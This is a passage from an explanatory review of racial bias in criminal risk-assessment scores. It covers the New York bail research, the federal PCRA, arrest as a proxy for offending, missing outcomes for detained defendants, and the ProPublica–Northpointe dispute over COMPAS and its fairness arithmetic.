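The calculation is exact for point totals like those staff add up for the PSA. It is only approximate for the PSA's final scores from 1 to 6, because different totals can convert to the same score.

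### The gap in New York

To apply the formula to real cases, the economists needed to know how inputs differed among people with equal misconduct potential, including those whom judges had detained. They estimated this as they had in their earlier work on New York, by extending the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who released everyone.

They then built a conventional risk model from 12 common inputs on criminal history, current charges and other characteristics, without race. Every input differed between Black and white defendants with the same potential for misconduct, although the evidence was weaker for drug charges. Nearly all the differences raised Black defendants' scores. For instance, prior felony convictions were more common among Black defendants than among white defendants who posed the same risk, and the model raised scores for those convictions.

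Overall, Arnold and colleagues found that the model scored Black defendants 2.5 percentage points, or about 8 percent, higher than white defendants with equal misconduct potential. The raw average scores were 34 percent for Black defendants and 31 percent for white defendants, so most of the raw gap was unwarranted by this measure. If the city had released the same share of defendants but chosen them by score, the release rate for Black defendants would have been about 5 percent lower than for white defendants with the same potential. The results were similar when the model predicted only missed hearings or only new arrests.

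This is the best evidence that ordinary inputs carry an unwarranted gap into a score. But it comes from a model the economists built themselves, so the gap could be larger or smaller in the PSA or in New York's own instrument. They also show that adjusting the inputs can remove the gap.

The economists call the gap "algorithmic discrimination" whatever its cause. Their example of a cause is bias in past policing and prosecution, which could give a Black defendant more convictions than a white defendant who had behaved the same way. But a gap could arise even if the records were perfectly accurate. Misconduct potential is a yes-or-no measure, so two people who would both come to court may have had quite different chances of missing it. If more Black defendants have missed hearings because they had unstable housing or no car, then even those who would come to court this time will tend to have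 worse records. The measure therefore shows that people who would behave alike get different scores, but not how much of the difference the police created.

### When a weight includes the effect of race

So far the weights have been fixed, but developers usually estimate them with a statistical model. Yang and Dobbie point out that the estimates change when race is left out of the model. The weight on a criminal record, for example, can then have two parts. The first is the record's own predictive value, which reflects how much more often people with a record miss court than people of the same race without one. The second is extra weight the record gains as a stand-in for race, because it is correlated with race and race is correlated with missing court.

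Yang and Dobbie give an example with 100 hypothetical defendants, 50 Black and 50 white. Forty of the Black defendants have a criminal record, compared with 15 of the white defendants. When the model includes race, having a record raises the predicted risk of missing court by 54.1 percentage points, and being Black raises it by 33.0. When they remove race from the model, having a record raises the predicted risk by 70.7 points.

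In the example, 72.7 percent of people with a record are Black, compared with 22.2 percent of people without one. Multiplying that difference of 50.5 percentage points by the 33-point effect of race gives the extra weight, about 16.7 points. When a model leaves out something that matters, the remaining inputs absorb part of its effect, which economists call omitted-variable bias.

The inflation in the weight adds 16.7 points to the predicted risk of every defendant with a record, Black or white. But Black defendants in the example are more likely to have a record, so the inflation disadvantages them as a group. Their average predicted risk is 67 percent, against 32 percent for white defendants. Without the stand-in value, the averages would be 64 and 37 percent.

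Removing the inflation therefore narrows the gap from 35 points to 27. The remaining 27 points arise because a record is itself predictive and more Black defendants have one. Yang and Dobbie would accept this remaining gap as race-neutral. By the standard of Arnold and colleagues, some or all of it could still be unwarranted, depending on how much records differ by race among people with the same misconduct potential. A developer could correct the weights as Yang and Dobbie recommend and still produce a score that fails Arnold and colleagues' test.

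Yang and Dobbie tested the kinds of inputs that the PSA uses and concluded that excluding every one correlated with race would leave almost none. They argue that developers should instead use race when calculating the weights, to separate out its influence, and then ignore it when scoring individuals.

### A test on federal offenders

*Risk, Race, & Recidivism* (Skeem and Lowenkamp, 2016) offers the most detailed defence against the proxy argument. It examines the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), which federal probation officers complete when a convicted person begins supervision in the community. Officers use it to decide how closely to supervise people and which services to offer. Judges do not use it for sentencing, and Lowenkamp, who worked for the federal courts' administrative office that developed it, advised against using it that way without further research.

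The PCRA has 15 items worth up to 18 points. Half of the points come from criminal history, a category that also includes being young. Employment and education can add three points. Social networks, a category that includes family problems and being unmarried, can also add three. Substance abuse can add two, and a poor attitude toward change can add one.

Skeem and Lowenkamp wanted to isolate race from other differences that affect risk, so they paired each Black offender with a white offender of the same age and sex who had committed the same type of offence. They tracked the arrests of these 33,074 people for at least a year.

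Black offenders scored 7.37 points on average and white offenders 6.23, a gap of about 1.1 points. Criminal history accounted for 66 percent of the gap, and employment and education for another 28 percent. Among criminal history items, the number of prior arrests contributed most. In the larger group before pairing, the gap was 1.9 points and criminal history accounted for 73 percent. Skeem and Lowenkamp calculated these percentages with the same kind of addition as the New York formula, but they compared whole groups instead of people with equal misconduct potential. The percentages therefore show which inputs produce the gap, but not how much of it is unwarranted.

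The researchers' main concern was predictive bias, which exists when the same score goes with different rates of reoffending in different groups. They found little of it:

| PCRA risk category | Any new arrest: Black | Any new arrest: white | Violent arrest: Black | Violent arrest: white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12% | 10% | 2% | 2% |
| Low/moderate | 30% | 27% | 8% | 7% |
| Moderate | 49% | 48% | 16% | 14% |
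| High | 62% | 66% | 23% | 19% |

The remaining differences were mostly slight overestimates of white offenders' risk of a violent arrest. Before pairing, the PCRA also overestimated their risk of any arrest. So the PCRA is close to calibrated, meaning that people with the same score have the outcome equally often, whatever their group. Among the paired offenders, adding race to the score barely improved the prediction of any new arrest. This suggests that the inflation Yang and Dobbie describe is small in the PCRA, since an input can stand in for race only to the extent that race would help predict the outcome.

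Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested Harcourt's claim that criminal history is a proxy for race. They used a definition from a 2001 psychiatry paper, under which criminal history is a proxy only if race alone predicts best. Race was a much weaker predictor, with a correlation of .05 with later violent arrest, compared with .21 for criminal history. They concluded that criminal history is instead a mediator, meaning it lies on the path between race and the outcome, and they estimated that 76 percent of the association between race and violent arrest ran through it.

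Harcourt's argument does not require criminal history to be a proxy for race. His prediction about prison populations requires only that Black prisoners have longer records and that officials base decisions on those records, which can increase disparity even if criminal history is a mediator. The PCRA results support the first condition, and Skeem and Lowenkamp concede that heavy reliance on criminal history at sentencing would add more to racial disparity than reliance on some other predictors. They reject the word "proxy", but they agree with Harcourt that criminal history accounts for most of the racial difference in scores.

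### Replies from the defenders

Defenders of the instruments point out that judges already consider criminal history without a score, and many states' sentencing guidelines require them to. Using data from four jurisdictions, Skeem and Lowenkamp calculated that Black offenders' criminal history scores under such guidelines were on average about a quarter of a standard deviation higher than white offenders'. The gap in PCRA scores was about a third of a standard deviation. Criminal history accounts for similar shares of the racial gap in PCRA scores and the racial gap in federal officers' pretrial detention recommendations.

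This is a good reply to critics who blame the instruments for introducing a new source of disparity, but it is weaker support for the remedy claim. A formula that weighs old convictions as heavily as judges did will reproduce the disparity that comes from them, even if it removes all implicit bias from the decision.

Defenders also argue that criminal records differ by race partly because offending does. Poverty, poor schools and segregated neighbourhoods can lead to more crime, and a score that ignored this difference would be less accurate. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite surveys of robbery victims, whose descriptions of their attackers roughly match the racial proportions in arrest records. They acknowledge that police have much more discretion over drug and public-order offences, and that researchers dispute how much of the overall disparity comes from offending and how much from enforcement.

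The argument has some force for violent crime. But even an accurate record of what someone did can be a poor predictor of what they will do next. The New York study found that Black defendants had worse records than white defendants who would behave the same way after release. Even if Black defendants' worse records reflected real differences in past offending, those differences alone would not make it fair to treat the two groups differently.

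Another reply, to Starr, is that removing employment and education makes a score depend more heavily on criminal history, the input that worries Harcourt. Skeem and Lowenkamp warn that this could worsen predictions and widen racial gaps, because broader instruments tend to predict better and correlate less with race. Their own data only partly support this. Substance abuse, attitudes and social networks contributed little to the gap, so including them dilutes the influence of criminal history. But employment and education supply a sixth of the PCRA's points and accounted for 28 percent of the gap, about as much per available point as criminal history.

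One advantage of inputs such as employment is that people can change them. Among high-risk offenders, 79 percent were unemployed at their first PCRA assessment and 49 percent at the second. In a later article, Starr allowed that courts might consider factors within a defendant's control, but it is hard to say whether unemployment is one of them.

### Which disagreements data can settle

Researchers can measure how much each input adds to a racial gap. Where courts assign judges almost at random, researchers can measure this among people with equal misconduct potential. They can also test whether a score predicts equally well for each group and how much accuracy an instrument loses without a disputed input, but few developers publish all of these results.

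Developers can also use data to choose how to count a criminal record. Skeem and Lowenkamp cite a review of 21 studies that found almost no difference between Black and white people on one criminal history scale, even though the scale predicted reoffending well. The size of the racial gap therefore depends partly on how an instrument measures criminal history. An instrument that counts every arrest may produce a larger gap than one that counts only certain convictions, and a developer can test whether including the extra arrests improves the predictions enough to justify the larger gap.

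It is hard to tell how much of a criminal record reflects the person's conduct and how much reflects where police were looking. Doing so requires evidence from outside police files, such as victim surveys or self-reported offending, and that evidence is better for robbery than for drug possession.

Data cannot settle whether a court may hold unemployment against someone who did not choose it, or whether Harcourt is right to care more about the racial make-up of a shrinking prison population than about its size. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that people could reasonably consider even a perfect measure of risk unfair to use. The PCRA is far from perfect, not least because it was tested against new arrests, which depend on what the police do as well as what the person does.

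## Arrest as a measure of crime, and the missing outcomes of people kept in jail

Developers can fit a risk instrument only to recorded events. For new crime, that event is usually an arrest, so a score for "new criminal activity" estimates how likely police are to arrest the person again. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2018), Mayson, a law professor and former public defender, treats the choice of what to predict as the key question about race and risk scores.

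Arrest is an imperfect measure of crime because police sometimes arrest the wrong person and, far more often, a crime leads to no arrest. Mayson cites FBI figures showing that in 2017 police made arrests for 45.6 percent of the violent offences they knew about and 17.6 percent of the property offences. Police never learn of many other crimes.

### Equal offending, unequal scores

Suppose a court releases 1,000 people from a heavily policed neighbourhood and 1,000 from a lightly policed one. In each group, 350 people commit a new offence. Police arrest 60 percent of the offenders in the first group and 40 percent in the second. The rearrest rate is therefore 21 percent in the first group and 14 percent in the second, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate.

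An instrument then sorts everyone into high or low risk, mostly by counting earlier arrests, which are also more common where there are more police. With invented numbers, the result could look like this:

| | Heavily policed | Lightly policed |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 550 | 200 |
| High scorers with a new arrest | 165 (30%) | 60 (30%) |
| High scorers with a new offence | 275 (50%) | 150 (75%) |
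| People with a low score | 450 | 800 |
| Low scorers with a new arrest | 45 (10%) | 80 (10%) |
| Low scorers with a new offence | 75 (17%) | 200 (25%) |

A researcher with only arrest records would find the score perfectly calibrated, because in both neighbourhoods 30 percent of high scorers and 10 percent of low scorers have a new arrest. But the score labels almost three times as many people high risk in the heavily policed neighbourhood, and high scorers there are much less likely to commit a new offence than high scorers in the other. Testing the score on more cases would not reveal the error, because those cases would have the same kind of arrest data. Skeem and Lowenkamp also tested the federal PCRA against arrests, so their finding that it is nearly calibrated has the same limit.

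### Mayson's two explanations

Mayson calculates that in 2017 the arrest rate for Black Americans was at least twice the white rate in every FBI category except drink-driving, liquor-law violations and drunkenness. For murder and robbery, it was about seven times as high. Such gaps can come from unequal enforcement, unequal offending or both, and Mayson criticizes people on each side of the debate for assuming one explanation without saying so.

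The evidence for unequal enforcement is strongest for drugs and other minor offences. Black and white Americans use marijuana at about the same rate, but police have arrested Black people for it much more often. Drug possession rarely has a victim who calls the police, so arrests depend heavily on where officers search. Mayson also cites a study in three cities that found large racial differences in young people's contact with police, even after accounting for the offences they admitted to. An instrument that predicts any arrest, including these minor ones, will tend to overstate the risk that Black defendants pose compared with white defendants.

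Leaving race out of the formula can make this worse. When Mayson was a public defender in New Orleans, police arrested Black men so routinely that three past arrests meant little, while three arrests on a white man's record were a warning sign. A formula that ignores race has to give both men the same points. Some developers have found this pattern in their data, where past misdemeanor convictions were less predictive of a serious new arrest for people of colour than for white people.

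Mayson argues that if groups really commit a particular crime at different rates, cleaner data will not remove the disparity. She compares prediction to a mirror because every forecast is based on the assumption that the future will resemble the past unless somebody intervenes. A forecast from an unequal past will therefore be unequal too. The same is true of a judge's hunch, which draws on vaguer and more anecdotal information than a formula does. Mayson attributes differences in crime rates to segregation and poverty, and rejects the idea that they reflect anything innate. She takes no position on whether Black and white Americans commit violent crime at different rates.

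The mirror comparison is a little too strong. The New York research showed that developers can adjust a score so that people of different races with the same misconduct potential get the same average score. But that adjustment still relies on recorded misconduct, and it doesn't remove any difference in average risk between the groups.

Mayson would have instruments predict something closer to the harm courts want to prevent, such as violent crime, and would abandon prediction where the data are too unreliable. This standard can be hard to meet, as Pennsylvania's sentencing commission found when it concluded that it could not predict violence accurately enough to justify giving judges the scores.

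### Whether arrests for violence are a better measure

Researchers often test risk scores against violent arrests because police have less discretion over whether to make them. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examined how well these arrests track violent offending, using police records of about 3.5 million violent incidents in 16 states, each with one victim and one offender. The records include the offender's race even when police arrested nobody, so the researchers could calculate what share of incidents led to an arrest for each racial group.

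Incidents with white offenders led to an arrest 56 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for Black offenders. This is the opposite of the pattern for drugs. The gap was wide for aggravated assault (62 versus 44 percent) and robbery (36 versus 19 percent), and small for murder and rape.

Much of the racial gap in arrest rates came from differences between places. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, and 89 percent of the offenders were Black. In the Nashville area, they made an arrest in 54 percent, and 57 percent of the offenders were Black. Police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates within each area, but when the two areas are combined, the arrest rate is 15 percentage points lower for Black offenders. An instrument built on the combined data would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people who are more common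 in Memphis. The same problem could affect instruments such as the PSA, whose developers pooled cases from about 300 jurisdictions.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The study's data cannot separate these explanations.

Police records also leave out crimes that nobody reported. A second study, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), combined police records with a national survey that asks people about crimes against them and whether the police knew. The researchers estimated how likely each kind of violent crime was to reach the police, then used those estimates to weight the police records. If half of all crimes of a certain kind reach the police, for example, each recorded one counts as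 two.

They estimated that about half of violent offences reach the police and one in five leads to an arrest:

| Share leading to an arrest | Known to police: Black offenders | Known to police: white offenders | All crimes: Black offenders | All crimes: white offenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 17% | 33% | 9% | 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 40% | 56% | 25% | 34% |
| Simple assault | 38% | 50% | 18% | 22% |
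| Sex offences | 22% | 24% | 5% | 5% |

The figures for all crimes are uncertain, especially for sex offences, which victims seldom report. When the researchers compared crimes with similar circumstances, such as the victim's injuries and relationship to the offender, the only clear gap that remained was for robbery, where the odds of arrest were 23 percent higher for white offenders.

These studies do not support the idea that violent arrests generally exaggerate Black offending. If anything, they point slightly the other way. That supports Skeem and Lowenkamp's decision to test the PCRA against violent arrests, but it does not make such arrests a reliable measure of what an individual has done. The racial pattern in the 2021 study varied with the victim's race and the place, and neither study could identify wrongful arrests. Arrests for sex offences are so rare that an instrument could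 rate a likely sex offender as safer than someone equally likely to commit an assault.

The 2021 study also warns that correcting a score using only rearrest data could make it more biased as a measure of reoffending. By the same reasoning, a fairness correction that appears to make a score less accurate makes it worse at predicting arrests, but may not make it worse at predicting crime.

### Missed hearings and flight

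Courts record missed hearings themselves, so this outcome depends much less on where police patrol. But instruments such as the PSA count a missed hearing the same way whether the person was deliberately trying to escape prosecution, forgot the date or could not find childcare. *How Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools Perpetuate Unfairness*, from HRDAG, a group of data scientists who work on human rights, quotes a public defender's complaint that the instruments "don't ask why someone might miss court."

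The distinction between missing a court date and fleeing matters because a reminder or a ride may be enough for someone who forgets or has no car, while a judge might reasonably detain someone who plans to flee. A score that combines the two can make a defendant who is too poor to get to court look like one who plans to flee.

### Outcomes nobody observes

Even a perfect record of crimes and missed hearings would cover only the people judges released. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have a known outcome, or "label". *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to illustrate it.

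Outcomes can be missing for a large share of defendants. In the cases that *Simple rules for complex decisions* (2017) analysed, judges set bail for 31 percent of defendants, and only 45 percent of those ever got out, so the outcome was missing for about 17 percent of all defendants. Court attendance records cannot supply it, because people in jail are brought to hearings under guard. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out that their attendance results from the detention decision and does not show whether they would have come on their own.

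Leaving these people out can bias a score in a direction critics may not expect. Suppose 100 white and 100 Black defendants have identical records, and 40 in each group would commit misconduct if released. Judges can also see things not in the record, such as whether a relative has come to court, and they hold Black defendants to a stricter standard. They release 80 white defendants, of whom 28 commit misconduct, and 60 Black defendants, of whom 15 do. The misconduct rate among those released is 35 percent for white defendants and 25 percent for Black defendants, although the true risk is 40 percent in both groups.

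A formula that ignores race would combine the two groups and predict 31 percent for everyone with that record. That prediction is too low for both groups, because judges kept the riskiest people in jail. If that record is more common among Black defendants, the error lowers their average score. A researcher who tested the formula on released defendants would conclude that it overestimated Black defendants' risk and underestimated white defendants' risk, when it actually underestimated both equally.

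Arnold and colleagues found this stricter standard in Miami and Philadelphia, so this kind of bias is a real possibility there. The bias could also go in the opposite direction. If judges have poorer information about Black defendants, as the New York research suggests, they will be worse at identifying which of them are safe to release. Data on released defendants could then overstate the risk of Black defendants relative to white defendants.

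Where courts assign defendants to lenient and strict judges almost at random, researchers can correct for the missing outcomes of jailed defendants with the method Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used in New York. Suppose that, among defendants with the same score, the misconduct rate of those released is 24 percent for judges who release 60 percent, 27 percent for judges who release 80 percent, and 28.5 percent for judges who release 90 percent. Extending that line to a judge who released everyone gives an estimate of 30 percent. Researchers can do this separately for Black and white defendants to check whether the same score corresponds to the same misconduct rate in both groups.

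The method works best where some judges release nearly everyone, because the line then has to be extended only slightly. It also needs many cases at each score. Other methods fill in the missing outcomes by assuming, for example, that people in jail would have behaved like released people with similar records. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy* notes that all such methods rest on unverifiable assumptions. Even if a judge released everyone, researchers would still have data on arrests rather than crimes, so filling in the missing outcomes does not correct for unequal policing.

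### Whether high scores lead to higher scores

Critics also worry about a feedback loop. A high score leads a judge to detain someone, detention makes a conviction more likely, and the conviction raises the person's score after the next arrest. If Black defendants start with higher scores, the gap could grow each time they return to court.

There is good evidence that detention leads to convictions. *The causal impact of bail on case outcomes for indigent defendants* (Lum, Ma and Baiocchi, 2017) studied public defenders' clients in New York City. It found that setting bail raised the chance of a guilty finding by 34 percent in cases where judges could reasonably have disagreed about bail. The formulas in instruments such as the PSA then count those convictions.

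Laufer (2020), in *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, also found that longer confinement sentences in Philadelphia led to more incarceration later. But this could happen without any risk score, because sentencing guidelines also call for harsher sentences for repeat offenders. The size of the feedback loop that the scores themselves create depends on how often a high score changes a judge's decision.

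To see how repeated assessments might add up, Laufer simulated them with a simple rule for the chance that a person is classified as high risk:

**pᵢ = pᵢ₋₁ × i/(i + 1) + Xᵢ₋₁ × 1/(i + 1)**

Here pᵢ is the chance of a high-risk classification at assessment number i, and Xᵢ₋₁ is 1 if the previous classification was high and 0 if it was low. Everyone starts with a chance of one-half. A person classified as high risk the first time has a two-thirds chance the second time, and a person classified as low risk has a one-third chance. Later classifications matter less, and the tenth has a weight of one-twelfth. Two people who start identical can therefore end up with very different chances of a high-risk classification because of early luck.

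Under this rule alone, a large group's average stays where it started. A gap between groups grows if each new assessment is slightly biased against one of them, and Laufer's simulations show that a bias too small to detect in one assessment can become visible after several. Standard validation studies would probably miss this because they follow people for only a year or two after a single score.

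The simulation shows that such a loop is possible, but not how large its effect is in any real court. In the simulation, a high-risk label always raises the person's later risk, whereas the PSA does not count earlier scores. Detention can even prevent a person from gaining some points, since people in jail cannot miss a hearing through their own fault.

Supervision could also contribute to the feedback loop. Laufer gives the example of a parole officer who responds to a high score by imposing a curfew. The curfew makes it harder for the parolee to keep a job, which raises the risk of further trouble. Closer supervision also gives officers more chances to notice violations. Both mechanisms are plausible, but the simulation does not measure them.

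Using convictions instead of arrests may not keep earlier bias out of the record. According to Laufer, Philadelphia's sentencing commission switched to convictions after the public opposed counting rearrests. But in *Contagious Discrimination*, Lu and Mungan (2026) use a theoretical model to argue that defendants who expect discriminatory arrests may accept worse plea bargains, even from a prosecutor who ignores race.

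### The reply that judges use the same records

The defenders' reply about criminal history also applies to the predicted outcome, because judges usually try to predict the same events from the same records. Judges are missing outcomes too, since a judge who detains someone never learns whether that person would have come back to court. Experience on the bench can therefore reinforce a mistaken belief about who is dangerous.

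Researchers can at least study these errors in a formula, which they can't do with a judge's intuition. They can remove drug arrests from the outcome, recalculate the weights and see whose scores change. Mayson therefore thinks that formulas have exposed the inequality in prediction more than they have created it, and that rejecting them would only make it harder to see. She expects judges' own predictions to produce greater racial disparity, although she concedes that the evidence that formulas are more accurate is not conclusive.

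This is a strong reply to anyone who would simply hand the prediction back to judges, but a weaker defence of the score itself, because researchers can measure the score's errors in predicting arrests much more easily than its errors in predicting crime. A judge who knows how the local police behave can also disregard a string of trivial arrests, as Mayson's New Orleans example suggests, while a fixed formula counts them the same way every time. It is unclear how often judges do this. Mayson also warns that if courts add a score to a judge's assessment of risk instead of replacing it, the disparities from both are likely to compound.

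## The COMPAS dispute and the arithmetic behind it

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, which makes COMPAS, rejected the finding. Both sides used the same records from one Florida county and agreed on most of the numbers, but disagreed about which ones measured bias. Within months, researchers proved that no realistic score could have met both sides' standards for fairness.

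### ProPublica's study of Broward County

Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, begin with two petty thefts. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old, and a friend tried to ride off on a child's bicycle and scooter, together worth $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, shoplifted tools worth $86.35. Borden had a record of juvenile misdemeanors, while Prater had served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS gave Borden 8 out of 10 and Prater 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

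Any imperfect score will produce some pairs like this, so the two cases prove little by themselves. The main evidence is in the article's companion piece, ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly for pretrial release. They then searched the county's criminal records up to 1 April 2016 for each person's name and date of birth. They found errors in just under 4 percent of a random sample of 400 cases.

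They tested for a new arrest within two years, the period in Northpointe's own guide. They counted new offences that led to a jail booking, and left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica combined the medium and high groups as "higher risk", which made a score of 5 its threshold. It cited Northpointe's guide, according to which supervision agencies take more interest in medium and high scores than in low ones. The final comparison covered 7,214 people, including 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants:

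| | Black, low risk | Black, higher risk | White, low risk | White, higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

### The measures of fairness

All the measures in the dispute come from these eight numbers. They differ in which people they count and which larger group they divide by:

| Measure | Who is counted | Out of whom | Black | White |
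|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | People with a new arrest | Everyone | 51% | 39% |
| Share labelled higher risk | People labelled higher risk | Everyone | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | People labelled higher risk | People with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | People labelled low risk | People with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | People with a new arrest | People labelled higher risk | 63% | 59% |
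| Negative predictive value | People with no new arrest | People labelled low risk | 65% | 71% |
| Accuracy | People with a correct label | Everyone | 64% | 67% |

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) names the fairness standards that people build from such measures. "Statistical parity" requires the same share of each group to get the higher-risk label. "Error rate balance" requires equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. "Predictive parity" requires equal PPVs, so that a higher-risk label is correct equally often for each group.

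Calibration requires equal rearrest rates across groups at each score, while predictive parity requires them for all people labeled higher-risk, taken together. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. Suppose that in both groups, half of the people with medium scores and three-quarters of those with high scores are arrested again, and that both scores count as higher-risk. If most people labeled higher-risk have medium scores in one group and high scores in the other, the label will be right more often in the second group.

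ProPublica's charge of bias concerned error rate balance, which COMPAS lacked. Among people with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have the higher-risk label. White defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have the low-risk label among people with a new arrest.

Which group COMPAS treats worse depends on the denominator. It gave a higher-risk label to 805 Black and 349 white defendants who had no new arrest. They make up 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white defendants with no new arrest, so by this comparison COMPAS treats Black defendants much worse. They also make up 37 percent of the Black defendants and 41 percent of the white defendants labelled higher risk, so by this comparison it treats white defendants slightly worse.

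Angwin and colleagues also judged the score "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip", because 61 percent of the people labelled higher risk had a new arrest. That comparison is a little unfair to COMPAS. Higher-risk labels assigned by coin flip would have been right about 45 percent of the time, because 45 percent of all the defendants in the data had a new arrest. Similarly, only 20 percent of the people COMPAS flagged for violence had a violent new arrest, but the rate among all defendants was about 11 percent.

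### The replies from Northpointe and from Flores and colleagues

In a short public statement, *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe "unequivocally" rejected the conclusion that COMPAS was racially biased. In a longer critique, the company argued that ProPublica had neglected the difference in base rates, and that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity and ranks defendants by risk about equally well within each race.

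ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* answers that a further analysis had accounted for base rates. The reporters had used logistic regression to compare defendants with the same age, sex, criminal history and later outcome, and Black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to get a medium or high score.

This answer is weaker than it looks because the regression compares people with the same later outcome, as error rates already do. It therefore repeats ProPublica's preferred measure with more controls. It also leaves out much of the information collected by the COMPAS questionnaire, which has more than 130 questions. The regression does show that differences in age and number of past offences don't explain the whole gap. Chouldechova found the same among defendants with no new arrest. The odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white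 ones, and still 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of priors and seriousness of the charge.

ProPublica made a clearer mistake with another statistic, the likelihood ratio. A higher-risk label multiplied the odds of a new arrest by 1.61 for Black defendants and by 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But in its own table, 59 percent of white defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with 63 percent of Black defendants. The label raised white defendants' odds by a larger factor, but their odds were lower to begin with.

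In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, three researchers with no stake in COMPAS, joined the dispute with *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They object that ProPublica ignored the established standards for detecting bias in educational and psychological tests, which call for a test of predictive bias. Lowenkamp also co-wrote the study that used such a test and found the federal PCRA nearly calibrated.

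They reanalysed the data on 5,278 Black and white defendants and found that COMPAS came close to passing this test:

| COMPAS category | New arrest: Black | New arrest: white |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 35% | 29% |
| Medium | 56% | 53% |
| High | 75% | 73% |

Adding race to a defendant's score, age and sex did not significantly improve the prediction. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well in both groups, with an area under the curve of 0.70 for Black defendants and 0.69 for white ones. The racial differences were larger for violent arrests. In the high category, 47 percent of Black defendants and 38 percent of white defendants were arrested for a violent offense, although the regression again found no significant effect of race. Where the scores were wrong, they tended to understate Black defendants' chance of a new arrest compared with white defendants'.

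Flores and colleagues also object that Northpointe designed these COMPAS scales for people on probation or parole, but ProPublica tested them on people awaiting trial. This is a fair reason to be cautious about applying the results elsewhere. But Broward County used the scales on people awaiting trial, so any unfairness ProPublica found there affected real defendants.

Their objection to merging the medium and high categories is weaker. When they counted only high scores as "high risk", the false positive rates fell to 14 percent for Black defendants and 5 percent for white defendants. The gap narrowed in percentage points, but Black defendants with no new arrest were now almost three times as likely as their white counterparts to be labeled high risk, a ratio ProPublica had also found.

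Flores and colleagues said they were not endorsing COMPAS or the use of risk scores at sentencing. They worried that a mistaken accusation of bias would stall efforts to reduce imprisonment, and they thought risk instruments could reduce racial bias even in an unfair system.

### Errors in the Broward data

ProPublica's data included too many rearrested people, an error that none of the main participants noticed for three years. Its records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone assessed after 1 April 2014 for a full two years. It correctly dropped such people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, counted 998 people who should have been dropped. Both Northpointe and Flores et al. had used the same faulty files.

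Removing those people lowers the overall rate of new arrests from 45.1 to 36.2 percent. It changes some of the fairness measures and leaves others alone:

| | Black: original | Black: corrected | White: original | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |

The false positive rates stay the same because they are calculated only from people with no new arrest, and all 998 extra people had one. The false negative rates barely change because the extra people had much the same mix of scores as the other people with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds despite its mistake. Correcting the mistake weakens Northpointe's case slightly more, because the difference between the two PPVs grows from four points to six. But the labels are still right more often for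 Black defendants, so the larger difference does not suggest that COMPAS exaggerated their risk.

The corrected figures share the originals' weaknesses as arrest data, and they leave out much of the context. *It's COMPASlicated*, a 2021 paper by Bao, Zhou and colleagues, pointed out that the two-year follow-up includes arrests after the original case had closed, when the defendant was no longer awaiting trial. It also described the choice of threshold as arbitrary.

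Bao and colleagues mainly criticize other computer scientists. ProPublica had published its data for anyone to use, and by 2019 it was perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on fair algorithms, according to Barenstein. Researchers used its records of Broward County defendants to show that their new methods made predictions fairer. Bao and colleagues argue that this practice treats the data as a reliable record of who committed crimes, and encourages people who know little about courts to draw conclusions about them. In some experiments, for example, a "high risk" prediction counted as the desirable result simply because the dataset codes a new arrest as the "positive" outcome.

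They advise against using COMPAS data as a general benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. The habit is hard to break because reviewers expect new methods to be tested on the same data as earlier ones. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts that the data contain no reliable record of the truth but uses them to allow comparison with earlier work. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the data in this field, credits the COMPAS data with drawing attention to fairness but doubts their value as a general benchmark.

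None of these faults explains why the two sides reached opposite conclusions. They would have disagreed even if the data had been perfect.

### Chouldechova's identity

Chouldechova showed that three of the measures, together with the base rate, are tied by an equation:

**False positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

Here p is the base rate, PPV is the share of higher-risk labels that are correct, and FNR is the false negative rate. The equation follows from counting people. In a group of N people, pN will be arrested again. The instrument misses a share FNR of them, so it correctly labels pN × (1 − FNR) people higher risk.

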